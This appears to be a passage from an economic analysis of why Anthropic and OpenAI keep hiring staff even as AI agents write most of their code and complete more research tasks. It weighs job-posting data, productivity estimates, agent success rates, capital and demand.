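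AI developers are therefore creating some jobs because other organisations adopt AI slowly. This delay gives work to the engineers who install the software, and it may also be protecting clerks at an insurer. If AI became good at installing itself, both groups could lose work.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings don't describe a company's current staff. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advert can lead to one hire, ten or none. According to FirstIn's list, OpenAI had been advertising one research post for more than three years and several engineering posts for more than two. These posts may be hard to fill, or the company may keep the adverts open and hire from them repeatedly.

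A small share of openings in research also doesn't mean that research hiring is falling. Suppose 20 per cent of a company's 200 openings are in research, and a year later 12 per cent of its 600 openings are. The share has fallen, but the number of research openings has risen from 40 to 72.

### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group. The State of AI points out that this figure describes code and doesn't show how many people the company needs, though people sometimes repeat it as a statement about engineers.

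Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains why the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity. That share depends on what counts as code, such as whether to include short scripts that are run once and thrown away. AI can also write a lot of extra code that adds little to the company's output, which raises the share without saving much time.

Claude's share of the code can rise this far without people writing less. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged an average of eight times as much code per day as in 2024, The Decoder reports. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, people still wrote 1.6 times as much per engineer as an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 per cent, they wrote 0.8 times as much. Some engineers have stopped writing code altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%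 of its own code* mentions one who hadn't written a line in five months but still had plenty of work.

Writing eight times as much code also increases useful work by less than eight times. In a simple model where code has a weight of one third in a team's output and everything else has a weight of two thirds, multiplying only the code by eight doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

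In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate of the gain was higher, at about four times as much output with the company's best models, according to VibeCodeHQ. People may overestimate how much a tool they enjoy has helped them, so a gain of two to four times seems more plausible than eight. Even a doubling could let a company with a fixed amount of software to write halve its engineering staff.

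Anthropic's engineers choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has similarly explained hiring more engineers by saying that someone still has to instruct the agents, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. Cherny had an interest in attracting recruits, but his list closely matches the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing.

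### How much research agents can do alone

OpenAI has published more detailed figures on research. It estimated coding agents' success rates on tasks its researchers gave them, grouping the tasks by how long each would take a person. EconoTimes reports the results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Research tasks that agents completed without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
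|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended even more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

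These rates don't measure the share of research that AI has automated, because researchers choose what to give the agents and are unlikely to choose work at which agents nearly always fail. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the improvement since March may not come only from better agents. If researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the rates would understate the progress.

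OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully in the previous six months. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day a researcher worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the researchers'. An agent may achieve much less in a day than a person does. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

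OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing or 40 per cent of its people. Taken literally, this answer means that six people with agents are worth at least as much to the team as ten without. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers consider agents a substitute for a sizeable minority of their team and still want most of their colleagues.

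### Why the companies keep hiring

One explanation is that people remain the bottleneck. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more work, the tasks hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and limit further progress. Suppose a project needs ten hours of monitoring and ten hours of writing code to run models. If agents complete 79 per cent of the monitoring and 25 per cent of the coding, people are left with 2.1 hours of monitoring and 7.5 hours of coding. Coding then rises from half of their work to more than three-quarters.

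That explains why the company still needs researchers, but not why it wants more of them. People now spend 9.6 hours on the project instead of 20, so half as many could do the same work. The company needs extra staff only if it takes on more than twice as many projects.

There is some evidence that OpenAI takes on more work as AI automates tasks. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix faulty experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026 because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped its sessions and spends the time improving other systems. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although computing capacity had grown too.

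However, a shortage of computing may limit research more than a shortage of people. The survey answers imply that losing 30 per cent of its computing would hurt a team about as much as losing 40 per cent of its members. Teams also quickly find new uses for spare computing. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but teams used about 85 per cent of the freed computing on other models. If researchers are already waiting for computing, hiring more researchers achieves little, which could be one reason that so few of the openings are in research.

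Growing demand is a better explanation for much of the total. Anthropic attributes its growth to new models and products that led customers to use more of its services. Even if each employee produced four times as much, as the poll suggests, a tenfold rise in work would require two and a half times as many people. Some work, such as negotiating contracts and installing the product, probably grows almost as fast as the number of customers. Software engineering should grow more slowly, because the same model can serve ten customers or ten thousand. Demand therefore explains the growth in sales jobs more easily than the growth in engineering jobs.

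It is also the explanation that applies least well to other firms. Improving Claude makes Anthropic's staff more productive and its product more attractive. An accounting firm that buys Claude may become more productive too, but its clients don't need ten times as many audits. Anthropic's rapid growth also doesn't mean that its customers are adding staff, since some may be paying for Claude instead of hiring.

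The companies can also afford to hire more people than they need. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Its personnel expenses for the first half of the year were about 2 per cent of that. Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI for business customers, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links OpenAI's hiring plan to data suggesting that it was losing those customers to Anthropic. If both companies double their sales teams to win the same contracts, they may end up with larger payrolls and unchanged market shares.

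Investors' money doesn't seem to have been essential at Anthropic, though, because the company took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Investors still help to pay for recruits indirectly. Nearly three-quarters of the increase in personnel expenses came from paying staff in shares, which costs the company no cash and appeals to recruits only while they expect the shares to hold their value. Personnel expenses for the half-year came to almost $600,000 per employee, even when divided among the larger workforce of September. A fall in the share price could make recruitment much harder even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

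Finally, the companies may be hiring for the models they have now while expecting much better ones. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 17 months after October 2026. If someone hired that October costs $1 million a year and adds $2 million a year to revenue, the company gains about $1.4 million by March 2028, even if AI then takes over the whole job. So an executive can expect large job losses and still approve a new hire.

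Being close to that goal may even be a reason to hire more. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company thinks it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has good reason to employ any researcher who can bring the goal closer, even if it will need them only briefly. By contrast, many of the executives Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed in other industries had already cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. AI developers' fast-growing revenue probably explains much of the difference.

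Demand seems the strongest of these explanations for total headcount, and the limits of current agents probably explain why AI developers still recruit engineers. Plentiful capital and competition make it easier to hire early. How long this will last is much harder to judge, because a company expecting to replace its staff in 2028 and one expecting to need them for decades might recruit at the same rate today.

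### Figures that could tell the explanations apart

All these explanations predict a rising headcount. The total also doesn't show large changes in the kinds of staff a company employs. For example, an AI developer might grow from 1,000 people, including 500 engineers, to 3,000 people, including 700 engineers, while producing five times as much software. It would employ more engineers but need 72 per cent fewer of them for each unit of software. If its output then stopped growing, further improvement of this kind would begin to eliminate jobs.

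The number of engineers per unit of finished output would therefore be more informative than headcount. If it keeps falling while the company still hires engineers, growing demand is keeping them employed. If it stops falling while the agents keep improving, the remaining human work is probably limiting output. Output would have to be measured in products and features that customers use, since Chen and Stratton found that finished work grows much more slowly than code.

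Job titles could distort this measure. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that over a quarter of what the company's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. If a salesperson builds a tool that an engineer would once have built, there are fewer engineers per unit of output, but part of the work has only moved to someone else.

Hiring of researchers would be a cleaner test of the demand explanation, because researchers don't serve customers directly. If agents complete more research without help and the companies recruit fewer researchers, AI is probably replacing some of them, unless a shortage of computing power is the cause. Research staff can also grow for other reasons. The work OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. The company attributes the increase partly to new hires and partly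 to the aftermath of a security incident in July.

The number of beginners the companies hire would be better evidence of what they expect. A company that expects AI to do a new graduate's job by 2028 has little reason to pay for years of training, so hiring many beginners would suggest that executives privately expect to need people for longer than their forecasts imply. Hiring few would be harder to interpret, since the companies might just need experienced people to direct and check the agents.

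OpenAI may soon provide a test of how much its hiring depends on capital. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round by $10 billion in October after some investors reduced their commitments. If OpenAI now hires less while its sales keep growing and its agents improve no faster than before, readily available capital probably drove much of the earlier hiring.

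Repeating Denain and Hutcheson's count in March 2027 would also help, particularly for the roles that help customers adopt AI. If the number of these roles falls while sales keep growing, customers are probably finding AI easier to install. Firms in other industries could then reorganise faster, and their staff would lose whatever protection slow adoption has given them.
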